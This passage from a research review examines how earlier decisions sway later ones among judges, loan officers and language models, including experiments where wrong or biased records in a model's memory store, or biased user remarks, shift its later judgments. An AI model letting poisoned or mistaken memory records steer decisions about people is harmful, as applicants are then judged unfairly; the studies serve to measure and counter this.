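| LLaMA-8B | 69–75% | 17–31% | 0–8% |
| People | 17–38% | 4–12% | 59–72% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate demand chasing, a human bias toward expecting high demand after high demand. The gambler's fallacy would lead someone to expect low demand instead.

The comparison probably overstates the difference. Suppose someone ignores demand and picks every order at random between 1 and 300. A very low order will usually be below both the demand that follows and the next order, so the next order will look like a move toward demand. The same happens in reverse with a very high order. The probability that this person seems to chase demand is two-thirds, rising to 83% after the largest quarter of errors. The models' orders varied less than this, which reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it.

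People usually kept the same order. When they changed it after a large error, they moved it toward demand 58% to 91% of the time, and GPT-4's rate was close to the upper figure. The clearest difference between people and the models is therefore that the models rarely repeated an order.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the models' early experience shaped their later decisions. GPT-4 moved its orders toward demand in 77.5% of the early rounds with the cheap product and in 80% of rounds after a switch to the expensive one. But a model that always chased demand at about the same rate would produce these figures without any memory of the first product. Not every model has to chase demand, since GPT-4o's average orders were within about 0.1% of the best quantity in a later experiment that supplied the formula for the best order and used a higher range of demand.

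Models and people can also respond differently to the order of evidence within one judgment. People may give more weight to early or late evidence depending on whether they revise their opinion as they go or only at the end. Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, tested language models for the same pattern and found that many diverged from people. Newer models had stronger order biases than their predecessors, so the smaller shifts that larger models showed in the 12-model study may not extend to every kind of sequence effect.

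### Asylum, parole and loan files

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model's ruling on one asylum, parole or loan file changes its ruling on the next. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between pairs of immigration cases, but it measured how features such as country of origin and profession affected the choice, not whether one choice affected the next. Yao and colleagues studied approval decisions made with past rulings in view, but a program had fetched those rulings from a memory store.

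Among the experiments with a shared context, the one with research proposals is the most similar to this kind of work, because the model accepts or rejects each proposal as a separate application. But an asylum file is much longer and contains testimony that the judge may not believe. More evidence could reduce the previous ruling's influence, but doubtful testimony could produce more close calls, where the 12-model study found the largest shifts.

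## The view that stored memory makes early decisions count for more

A ruling in a shared context can only influence cases in the same conversation. A program with a memory store can retrieve that ruling a year later, show it to the model with a new case, and then store the new decision as well. If the first ruling was wrong, it may cause further errors, which enter the store and cause more. This amplification would make the earliest decisions matter more than any others.

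Experiments show that wrong records in memory cause some models to make new errors. It is much less clear whether those errors then multiply, because few researchers have added a model's own mistakes back to its memory and tracked what happened.

### A chain of errors

Suppose a program shows each wrong record to the model with k later close calls, and the record turns each of them wrong with probability p. The record then causes k·p new errors on average, each of those causes k·p more, and so on. With p = 0.25, the chain dies out if k is 2 and grows if k is 5:

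| | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 1 | 1 |
| Errors it causes directly | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Errors those cause | 0.25 | 1.56 |
| Errors at the tenth step | 0.001 | 9.3 |
| Total up to the tenth step | 2.0 | 42.6 |

The dividing line is k·p = 1, but a chain of errors above it can still end by chance. With k = 5, about 24% of wrong records cause no new errors, and about 55% of chains eventually stop.

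Extra errors still matter when k·p is below 1. With k·p = 0.5, each original error leads to one more on average. A system that would get 10% of its close calls wrong without memory would therefore rise to an error rate of about 20% on those calls and stay there. This calculation is a simplification, since people may correct records and good records may prevent errors.

Early records tend to be used more often than later ones. If a program stores every decision and fetches three past cases for each new one, it uses each record about three times on average. But if it picks them at random, after 1,000 cases it will have used the tenth record about 14 times and the 500th only about twice, because each record was more likely to be picked when the store was small. Real systems usually pick cases by similarity, so an early record of a common type of case might be fetched constantly and one of a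 rare type hardly ever.

### Recorded outcomes and close calls

The best evidence on p comes from Yao and colleagues, whose test cases include the refund request about hot water that runs out after ten minutes. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules, Apple's warranty and the IRS's rules on waiving penalties, and wrote 310 requests to be decided under them. They kept the 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some of four trial runs and denied in others. The model then decided each of these again after reading three near-copies of it, presented as past cases. The facts called for approval in some near-copies and denial in others.

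DeepSeek's approval rate rose by 39.1 percentage points (95% interval 29 to 49) when the three recorded outcomes were changed from denial to approval and the facts stayed the same. The rate rose under all nine policies. In the hot-water case, the model approved the refund in none of six runs when the past cases were recorded as denials and in all six when the same cases were recorded as approvals. The table gives the approval rate across all 65 requests, which was 51.5% when the model saw no past cases.

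| Recorded outcomes | Past facts call for approval | Past facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Three denials | 6.4% | 32.1% |

The middle row shows that the facts of past cases have the opposite effect. Without any recorded outcomes, strong past cases made DeepSeek about 24 points less likely to approve the new request than weak ones did. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience compared with another guest having no running water at all. This could be a contrast effect. The model may also be using the strong cases to work out what the new request lacks, and Yao and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

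When the records were right, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The approval rate was 40% with a record of a strong case being approved and 32% with a record of a weak case being denied. When the records were wrong, the effects added up, and the rate was 77% with a record of a weak case being approved and 6% with a record of a strong case being denied. This is partly reasonable, because if a company refunded a guest for a slightly crooked shower head, a guest without hot water has an even better claim. But it also means that a wrong record can influence later decisions more than a correct one, which is a problem for a system that learns from its own decisions.

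Three people who knew only the written policy also judged 40 of the requests. When the recorded outcomes of past cases matched their consensus, DeepSeek agreed with that consensus about 20 percentage points more often than it did without past cases. When the outcomes contradicted the consensus, it agreed about 19 points less often.

Some of the 65 requests selected as close calls may not have been close. When Yao and colleagues ran each request 34 more times without past cases, only 24 stayed between 25% and 75% approval. The recorded outcomes had about the same effect on the other 41 (41.5 points, compared with 35.1 for the 24), so they can also change decisions on requests that the model usually decides one way.

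The influence of earlier decisions depends heavily on how similar those cases are to the current one. When DeepSeek was given near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their outcomes moved its approval rate by only 6 percentage points, which could be chance.

### Larger models and the facts

Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to three Claude and three GPT models. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, changing only the detail that made each request a close call. The table shows two changes in the approval rate, in percentage points. The outcome effect is the change when the past cases show approvals instead of denials. The facts effect is the change when strong past cases replace weak ones, with no outcomes shown.

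| Model | Outcome effect, first set | Outcome effect, second set | Facts effect, first set | Facts effect, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
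| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four of the seven models shifted toward the recorded outcomes. The outcomes had no clear average effect on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Sol shifted slightly away from them with the second set. Opus and Sol are the largest models in their families, so greater capability may partly protect against wrong records. However, an average near zero can hide shifts in both directions. With the second set, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 of the requests and less likely to approve 20.

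The facts of past cases influenced all six Claude and GPT models, which were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve when those cases were strong. A developer who deleted the recorded outcomes but kept the facts would therefore remove only one of the two influences.

### Two instructions and a store with wrong records

Telling the model about the problem helped only partly. In a separate run, the outcome effect for DeepSeek was 39.0 points without any warning. It fell to 21.8 points when the model was told that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly and that the written criteria were decisive, but only to 29.1 when it was told outright not to rely on past decisions. In a test with invented policies, letting the model reason in writing before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5.

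To test a setup closer to a working system, Yao and colleagues put all 780 near-copies in a memory store and had a keyword search fetch the three most similar ones for each request. Reversing every recorded outcome in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points toward the wrong outcomes. When they removed the near-copies of the request, so that the search returned less similar cases, the shift was 15.6 points. They detected no such shift for Opus or Sol.

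Even with correct records, though, Opus agreed with the human consensus about 20 percentage points less often than it did with no past cases, and Sol about 15 points less often. The policy didn't directly settle most of these requests, so disagreement with the consensus isn't necessarily an error. Still, adding a memory store to make decisions more accurate can make them less accurate.

The same test allows a rough estimate of p. Changing all three fetched outcomes from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 71.0 points with the full store and by 25.1 points without the request's own near-copies. If each of the three records contributed equally, one wrong record would change about 24% of close calls with the full store and 8% without the near-copies. For a chain of errors to grow, the program would have to show the record with more than four later close calls in the first case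 and about twelve in the second. Both numbers exceed the average of three, but an early record of a common type of request could reach them. Yao and colleagues didn't put DeepSeek's new decisions back into the store, so they measured how stored outcomes affect a new decision, but not how that decision affects later ones.

These figures don't carry over to asylum, parole or loan files. The requests concerned refunds, warranties and claims, each described in a short fact sheet. Yao and colleagues also chose close calls and wrote near-copies of them. Most cases in a real queue are easier, which would make the overall effect smaller. Near-copies are probably also rarer among asylum claims than among complaints about hot water.

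### Agents that store their own work

Other researchers have let AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) add their own results to memory and draw on them later, though the tasks don't involve judging people. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, which answered questions about hospital records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model. Each agent started with 100 to 180 examples and worked through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

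| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that passed a check against the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything made the agents perform worse than storing nothing in two of the three settings and made almost no difference in the third. When a new task resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce an output similar to the stored one, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. This spreads good results as well as bad ones, so memory improved performance when a reliable check controlled what was stored.

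To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test but replaced stored results with correct ones whenever the agent fetched them. The agent did better with the corrected memory. When it stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened as the run went on, but when it used the strict check, the gap closed after about 2,000 tasks. Amplification would widen the gap, but a chain of errors that dies out would also widen it for a while, because the error rate takes time to reach its new level. The store was also filling up with new errors unrelated to earlier ones.

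An error can also survive the deletion of the record that caused it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe the following cycle, which they call error reproduction:

1. The agent writes a general rule based on past tasks, and the rule is wrong.
2. The agent follows the rule in a later task.
3. The record of that task goes into memory, including the mistaken actions.
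4. The agent reads the record and derives the same wrong rule again, even if someone has deleted the original.

They propose keeping the records of past tasks but discarding each rule after a single use. They tested this with three models on household chores, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text. After ten rounds, agents using this method succeeded in 59.9% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only rules and 53.5% for agents that stored only records.

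A more direct comparison used the same method and varied only whether the agent stored its rules or discarded them. Discarding them raised the success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% for Llama-4-Scout on household chores, but only from 92.7% to 96.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Storing rules lowered success for both models, but the comparison doesn't show whether this was because errors led to more errors or because the agent kept using bad rules.

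Wang and colleagues looked for reproduction by tracing which rules descended from which. They flagged a rule if agents that had fetched it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that hadn't. In most of the six settings, rules that descended from a flagged rule were flagged more often, by up to 55 points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since an agent would fetch both the old rule and the new one for tasks it usually fails. Wang and colleagues accept this and say the figures can't establish a causal amplification factor.

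In another of their tests, wrong rules did little immediate damage. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of 30 office-style tasks without rules and 40% with useful ones. With deliberately wrong rules, it completed 20%, about one task fewer than without rules.

Running summaries have a similar weakness, because the model writes each new version from the previous one. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent whose summary wrongly stated that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent repeatedly observed that the pot was empty, yet the claim survived several rewrites, including one in which the agent corrected a mistake about its own location. The claim eventually disappeared from the summary without being corrected. Choi and colleagues picked this run after the fact, so it shows that such errors can persist but not how often they do.

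### Prejudice that enters from outside

Errors in stored memory can also come from users. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, simulated users who mention their prejudices in passing. Six models, each tested with three memory systems, answered 100 ordinary questions in a row. Another model had rewritten up to 30% of the questions to include a biased remark, such as one blaming a setback at work on the supposed traits of some group.

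After every 20 questions, Ma and colleagues tested the models on decisions such as where a person's salary should rank or how far to trust them with credit. The people in each test differed only in a trait such as race, age or religion. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

With the most biased questions, this figure rose by 5.65 points over 80 questions for DeepSeek-V3.1 with one memory system and by 1.72 with another. It barely changed for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, even with the highest share of biased remarks. Bias also rose less in the small model Llama-3.2-3B than in the larger open models, perhaps because it made less use of its memory. When the remarks concerned only one kind of prejudice, bias also increased in about 70% of the comparisons involving other traits, whereas random variation alone would produce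 an increase in roughly half.

The growing bias in DeepSeek-V3.1 isn't evidence of amplification as defined here. The experimenters kept adding biased remarks, so the store contained more of them at each test, and they never stored the model's answers to the test decisions. The results do show that a prejudice can pass from a user's casual remark into an unrelated judgment about someone else.

Ma and colleagues also compared two countermeasures. One was a standing instruction to stay neutral and ignore biased history. The other was memory tagging, in which a separate model without access to the long-term memory checks the stored text for bias. If it finds any, it adds a tag naming the kind of prejudice and whom it favours, and the main model receives the tag with the text. With one memory system, the instruction reduced the growth in bias by 4% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 15% for Claude Haiku 3,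 while tagging reduced it by about 55% for both.

Tagging works only if the checking model can recognise the bias. With Llama-3.2-3B as the checker, bias grew somewhat more than with no countermeasure in three of the six combinations of model and memory system, and less in the other three. The tags may work better than the standing instruction because each tag identifies a specific problem in a specific record, whereas the instruction sometimes led the models to overcompensate in favour of disadvantaged groups.

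A biased evaluator can also introduce bias into stored memory. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an evaluator that preferred long answers choose the best of four answers to each question, and stored the winners. A second agent, without the evaluator, then used this store to answer new questions. With an older DeepSeek model, this agent behaved measurably differently from one with an unbiased store, and summarising the stored answers removed 84% of the difference. The newer DeepSeek V4-Pro showed no difference, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was tested in a single run.

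Liu also tried an evaluator that preferred answers citing authorities, and in 15 controlled runs this preference never passed to the second agent. But the evaluator may have put little bias into the store, because in at least some of the runs the candidate answers scored about the same however many authorities they cited. The length test has a similar problem, since the stored answers averaged 298 words instead of 290. The second agent's answers also did not go back into memory, so the experiment tested whether a bias passes on once, not whether it grows.

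### Lenders that see only the loans they made

Retraining can preserve early errors even when no past cases are stored. Training a language model on its own outputs usually did not strengthen a trait, but a lender also faces what researchers call the selective labels problem, because it sees repayment only from the applicants it approved.

Suppose a lender approves applicants from any group that it expects to repay at least 75% of the time. One group would repay 85% of the time, but the lender's model estimates 70%. The lender refuses everyone in the group, so it gets no new repayment data about them, and the estimate stays at 70% after each retraining.

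When the model's estimate is too high, the lender finds out and corrects it, so only estimates that are too low persist. If a group repays 70% of the time and the model estimates 85%, the lender approves the applicants, sees 30% of them default and lowers the estimate.

Bad luck with the first few borrowers is enough to cause such a lock-in. If a group repays 85% of the time and the lender estimates that rate from 20 early loans, there is about a 7% chance that the estimate will be 70% or lower. With 200 early loans, an estimate below 75% would be extremely unlikely. Early decisions count for more here because they determine whether the lender collects any further evidence.

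*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulated a lender whose first training data included no borrowers from a certain group who had repaid. The group made up 15% of applicants, and the lender refused all its members in every later round. In another simulation, tightening the approval standard once, in the first round, had the same lasting effect.

The lender would have had trouble noticing the problem. A common measure of a credit model is the probability that it ranks a random borrower who repays above a random one who defaults, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the data the lender could see, the model that excluded the group scored 0.81, and a model that had started with representative data scored 0.80. On all applicants, the first model scored 0.66 and the second 0.76.

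Retraining can also make an error larger. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a deliberately extreme example. Applicants are of two types, making up 90% and 10% of the total, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, between zero and some maximum, that sets how strongly it prefers the rarer type. At zero it approves everyone, which is the right answer. At any weight above zero, it approves only the rarer type. Because those applicants all repay, the preference looks successful, and the next retraining raises the weight to its maximum, turning even a tiny early error into the largest possible one. The proof shows that this can happen, but doesn't show that it is common among real lenders.

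In real lending, much of the information about who would repay is missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from LendingClub, an American online lender that issued 53,367 loans that year and rejected 337,277 applications. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants, 86% of the total, would have repaid. Courts have the same gap, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions as its example. Judges and parole boards learn how people behave on release only by releasing them.

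The lender Monedo collected some of the missing data by approving some loans at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used these loans to check credit models trained only on previously accepted customers. When they judged a model on accepted customers alone, their estimate of its ranking score was typically off by 0.12, a large error on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They say such estimates make lenders too optimistic about their models.

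Lenders often guess whether rejected applicants would have repaid and add the guesses to the training data, a practice known as reject inference. The best method that Kozodoi and colleagues tried reduced the share of bad loans among those a model would approve from 23.9% to 22.1%. The worst method, which assumed that every rejected applicant would have defaulted, raised the share to 31.4%. A lender who assumes this takes each past refusal as proof that the refusal was right, much as a model does when it follows the recorded outcomes in a memory store. The study measured accuracy across all borrowers, so it doesn't show whether Monedo had excluded any particular group of people who would have repaid.

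## The view that AI systems without memory avoid the problem

An AI system can't carry an early mistake into later cases if it keeps nothing from one case to the next. Suppose an asylum office used a program that reads one file at a time, stores nothing afterwards and never changes. In the notation used earlier for memory loops, the memory term disappears:

decision(t) = f(case(t), chance)

Neither the previous applicant's file nor the ruling on it appears in the formula, so they can't affect the decision.

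No instruction to a human judge can offer the same guarantee, because the guarantee depends on what the program receives, not on how well it behaves. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) use this argument in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* to justify checking human reviewers against a model, which can't react to the order of the files because it never sees that order. A single model would also apply one standard everywhere, unlike the New York immigration judges, whose grant rates differed widely.

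However, the guarantee covers only the model, not the procedure around it. If an office had 100 places a month and filled them in order of arrival, an applicant's chances would still depend on how many earlier applicants the model had approved.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A system without memory can be free of path dependence and still be much less accurate than the judge it replaces, as a program that refused every applicant would be. Even a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of removing the bias. Even in the asylum sample with the largest effect, a judge who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would make only about 0.8 extra mistakes per hundred decisions, for a total of about 25.8. A replacement that was right 74% of the time would make 26.

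Answers from AI systems without memory can also vary at random. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Sierra Liu (2026) gave invented legal cases to five chat models, with a separate conversation for each run. In one case, the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence on a ten-point scale. The ratings ranged from 3 to 9, although the versions of the case differed only in whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State. This variation would matter as much to the defendant as bias from an earlier case, even though no earlier case caused it.

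Some biases don't depend on order. In a discrimination case in the same study, all five models awarded more compensation on average when the employer was a prestigious company, from about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much. The exact ratios are uncertain because each average came from at most ten runs and the awards varied widely.

A model trained on past human rulings can learn such biases. It would mostly not learn sequence effects if the cases reached the judges in random order, because the case files don't show what the judge decided just before. If judges granted a certain kind of claim 48% of the time after a grant and 52% after a denial, the model would learn a rate of about 50%.

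But a sequence effect that falls mainly on one group can turn into a constant bias. In Cook County, the rise in sentences after a murder case was 131 days larger for Black defendants than for others. The rise affected about 6% of defendants, so if that share is the same for Black defendants, it adds about eight days to the average racial gap across all cases. A model trained on these records could learn those eight days as part of the normal sentence for Black defendants, either from race itself or from related facts such as neighbourhood, and add them whether or not the previous case was a murder.

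### Systems in use

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, uses two AI tools. One summarises applicants' interview transcripts, and the other, a search tool, answers caseworkers' questions about official policy on the applicant's country. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026. The minister Alex Norris said in *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, that caseworkers can't use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence themselves.

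The official descriptions mention only the applicant's own transcript as input to the summaries, but outsiders can't confirm that nothing else is used because the Home Office hasn't published the tool's instructions. The search tool works as a chat. If it keeps earlier messages in its context, a caseworker who asked about two claims in one chat would put both in the same context.

*What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the immigration-services company Alma, describes an American tool designed to compare written accounts across asylum and refugee applications and flag similar wording to officers as a possible sign of fraud. A congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) also lists a fraud-screening tool for asylum claims and a score that helps officials decide whether to keep an immigrant in detention.

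Comparing applications may be a sensible way to find copied stories, but it makes the order of filing matter. If two people from the same village describe the same attack in similar words, the first application may have nothing to match when an officer reviews it, while the second gets flagged.

Courts use software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and some American parole boards use similar scores. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) discusses the best-known example, COMPAS, which gives judges a risk assessment for each defendant. COMPAS is a commercial product, and its inner workings are hard to check. Lenders use credit scorecards, and can let the score decide the application or pass it to a loan officer.

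| System | Decides or advises | Carries anything between cases |
|---|---|---|
| British interview summaries | Advises | Not known to |
| British policy search | Advises | Not known to, but a shared chat might |
| American text comparison | Advises | Yes, the wording of other applications |
| Reoffending-risk scores | Advises | Not known to |
| Credit scorecards | Either | Not unless the lender retrains them |

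### People who still read cases in order

Most of these systems only advise, so a person still decides the cases in sequence and can be influenced by the previous one. How much the advice helps depends on when that person follows it. Suppose granting one claim lowers a caseworker's chance of granting the next by four percentage points. If the caseworker then adopts an AI's recommendation in a random 80% of cases, the effect falls to 0.8 points, because the caseworker judges only the remaining 20%. But people probably follow advice most readily when a case is clear, and earlier rulings matter most in close calls. If earlier rulings affected only close calls and the caseworker still decided all of those alone, the effect would stay at four points.

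The British summaries aren't meant to recommend a decision, so they offer even less protection. They could conceivably make the problem worse by speeding up the work. In the pilot described in the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster. Loan officers who read a file faster were more biased by the previous one, though haste may not have been the cause. The pilot didn't measure how earlier cases affected later decisions, and caseworkers might spend the saved time on the harder parts of a claim.

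An AI's advice can also become an anchor. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) proposes that people start from the AI's answer and stop adjusting too soon, because adjusting takes effort. Its first experiment tested whether giving people more time would help them move away from the AI's answer.

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins questions whether following AI advice should be called a bias. He notes that the advice usually improves people's decisions, but that people with advice still tend to do worse than the AI alone. If so, they would often do better to follow the advice more closely. Following it would also weaken the influence of the previous case, if the AI had no memory of that case. These experiments on advice address a different question, which is how far people rely on the AI's answer for the current case.

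Echterhoff and colleagues did study sequences of human decisions, but they didn't give the reviewers any advice. Their main data were 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers on applications to a graduate programme at an American university. They trained a model to predict the admissions committee's final decision from 305 facts about each applicant, which it did with 98% accuracy. They then used it to change some of the reviewers' decisions afterwards:

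1. Count the decisions since the reviewer last accepted someone.
2. Convert this count into a probability that the reviewer is biased. The longer the run of rejections, the higher the probability.
3. Decide at random, with that probability, whether to treat the current decision as biased.
4. If it counts as biased, and the reviewer rejected an applicant whom the model would accept, change the rejection to an acceptance.

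The changes raised agreement with the committee by about 2%. Among applicants the committee admitted, the share with a favourable decision rose from 90% to 97%. These gains don't show that the method removed a sequence effect, because a model whose decisions nearly always match the committee's will improve agreement wherever it changes a reviewer's decision, whether or not the reviewer was biased. The committee's decisions also depended partly on the reviewers' recommendations, so they weren't an independent standard.

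Echterhoff and colleagues measured bias as the correlation between the number of decisions since the last acceptance and the current decision. It changed little, from −0.25 to −0.24. The negative correlation means that reviewers accepted fewer people the longer they had gone without accepting anyone. That looks like positive dependence, although Echterhoff and colleagues mainly warn of the opposite, that a reviewer will accept a weak applicant after many rejections. But pooling strict and lenient reviewers could produce the same correlation, as it does with judges. The reviewers also chose the order of their files, so they may have read those of similar applicants one after another.

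In a second experiment, 90 online workers read product reviews and said whether the product interested them. When a program chose the order of the reviews, their answers matched the reviewers' star ratings about 7% more often, and in the more successful version the correlation shrank from −0.22 to −0.15. But a worker who isn't interested in a highly rated product hasn't made a mistake, so this is weak evidence about decisions that have a right answer.

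### The same mistake for every applicant

A fixed model removes the influence of one case on another, but it also repeats its own mistakes. Suppose 1,000 applicants each face a 10% risk of a wrongful refusal. If the mistakes are unrelated, the expected number of wrongful refusals is 100, and the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120. Suppose instead that all 1,000 files contain the same phrase, and there is a 10% chance that the model misreads it and refuses them all. The expected number is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

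A second opinion from the same model doesn't help much either. If two judges each make a mistake in 10% of cases, independently of each other, both will be wrong about the same applicant only 1% of the time. Real judges share some misconceptions, so the true figure would be higher, but two opinions from a fixed model reflect all the same misconceptions. Similarly, a borrower gains little by trying a second bank that uses the same scorecard as the first.

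Repeated mistakes are easier to find than sequence effects. A tester can change one detail in a file and see whether the answer changes. An office that finds a fault can correct it once and search for the other people affected. An asylum file, by contrast, does not show whether the judge had just granted someone else's claim.

However, someone has to look for the mistakes. In the British pilot, specialists checked every interview summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office found that the remaining summaries made no apparent difference to the quality of decisions. This is weak evidence about normal use, where caseworkers may receive the bad summaries too. According to Open Rights Group, experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026.

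Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of the 203 summaries the Home Office checked (22%) failed. The Home Office hasn't published its marking form, so a failure may not mean what it did in the pilot. A failed summary also may not lead to a wrong decision, especially if the caseworker reads the whole transcript, as the minister says they must. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that calls for the tools to be suspended, that caseworkers don't have to check a summary against the transcript. If the model tended to leave out a certain kind of detail, such as a date or a threat against a relative, it could do so in hundreds of claims, and each caseworker would see only a few of them.

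### Hungry judges as an argument for AI

People who favour AI in courts often compare it with human judges at their worst. Chatziathanasiou quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who answered concerns about biased algorithms by saying that judges' decisions depend on whether they are hungry. The evidence for that claim comes from the disputed study of Israeli parole boards, and Chatziathanasiou argues that the study is a poor reason to bring AI into law.

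One of his objections is that almost any software looks better than a judge whose hunger keeps people in prison. This makes it easy to overlook the software's own risks, including biased inputs and judges who trust it too much. In an experiment he cites, warnings against relying on advice from such software had very little effect. He uses the term "problem gerrymandering" for selecting facts to make a preferred solution look necessary. He writes that if Israel had handed these decisions to an algorithm because of the study, it would have created new risks without fixing an existing problem.

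He also worries about trust in the courts, which need public support to stay independent. For example, the German far-right party AfD cited the study in a post suggesting that judges go on a diet so they would sentence more harshly.

Chatziathanasiou accepts that judges may be biased in other ways and that software could help them. His conclusion that there is no hungry-judge effect now looks too strong, because newer Israeli data again show a decline, though a smaller one, whatever its cause. Advocates of memoryless systems can also cite better evidence of sequence bias from the studies of asylum judges and Indian loan officers.

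This evidence answers his objection that the problem may not exist, but it doesn't show that AI is the best solution. The average effect among asylum judges was small, and paying the loan officers for accuracy almost eliminated their bias.

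## What decides the direction of the effect, and when influence is proper

Asylum judges tend to alternate their rulings, while Old Bailey juries tended to repeat theirs, and nobody has yet explained the difference. Researchers also disagree about whether reacting to an earlier case is always a mistake. The effects they report range from 0.5 to 39 percentage points.

### Five explanations for the direction

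The table compares six human studies. "Away" means the next ruling moved away from the earlier case, and "toward" means it moved closer to it.

| Decision makers | Direction | Who decided | Kind of ruling | When the two cases were more alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | Away | One person | Yes or no | Stronger effect |
| Scholarship and job interviewers | Away | One person | Ratings and votes | Stronger effect |
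| Indian loan officers | Away | One person | Yes or no | Not tested |
| Old Bailey juries | Toward | A group | Guilty or not guilty | Stronger effect |
| Cook County judges | Toward | One person | Length of sentence | Stronger effect |
| Judges sentencing two invented offenders | Toward | One person | Length of sentence | Not tested |

Similarity strengthened the effect in all four studies that tested it. The effect ran in one direction in two of those studies and in the opposite direction in the other two, so similarity seems to influence the size of the effect but not its direction.

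A jury has to agree, which might favour a verdict that all its members have just accepted in a similar case. But sentencing judges moved toward the earlier case with no group to persuade, so repetition doesn't require a group decision. Only one of these studies involved groups, so they don't rule out that group decisions encourage repetition.

Whether a judgment is a number or a yes or no doesn't explain the direction either. The juries moved toward the previous judgment even though they had no numbers to serve as anchors. *Love at second sight* (Taubert, Van der Burg and Alais, 2016) found the same movement when 16 people briefly saw 300 faces and called each one attractive or not. Interviewers did give numerical ratings, but these moved away from the previous candidate's.

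How memorable a case is may determine how much it influences later decisions, but it doesn't predict the direction of the effect. A murder is more memorable than a routine claim, and Srinivasan suggests that sentences rose most for defendants who called the murderer to mind. Chen and colleagues use much the same idea to explain why asylum judges reacted more to recent and similar cases, but those judges moved in the opposite direction, away from their earlier decisions.

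The statistical method can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect, but it doesn't easily explain why the asylum and jury studies disagree. The asylum study found negative dependence even though any leftover differences between judges would tend to hide it. The lower jury estimate was still positive, although it came from comparing each jury with itself, which tends to hide positive dependence.

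The method of analysis matters more in a study of Olympic diving judges, where it can reverse the correlation. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* (Kramer, 2017) analysed 3,872 scores from eight finals. Across a whole final, each judge's scores were positively correlated with that judge's previous scores, because divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower, which makes neighbouring scores similar. Within rounds, the correlation was negative in six finals and zero in two, averaging −0.21. Kramer concludes that judges contrasted each dive with the one before.

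The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Each round has only eight dives, so even unrelated scores would have an expected correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14. The teams also dive in the same order every round. If a strong team happens to follow a weak one, it does so five or six times in front of all 11 judges, and the scores alternate because the quality of the dives alternates. Each final therefore counts as a single random order, and there are only eight finals.

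### Looking for similarities or differences

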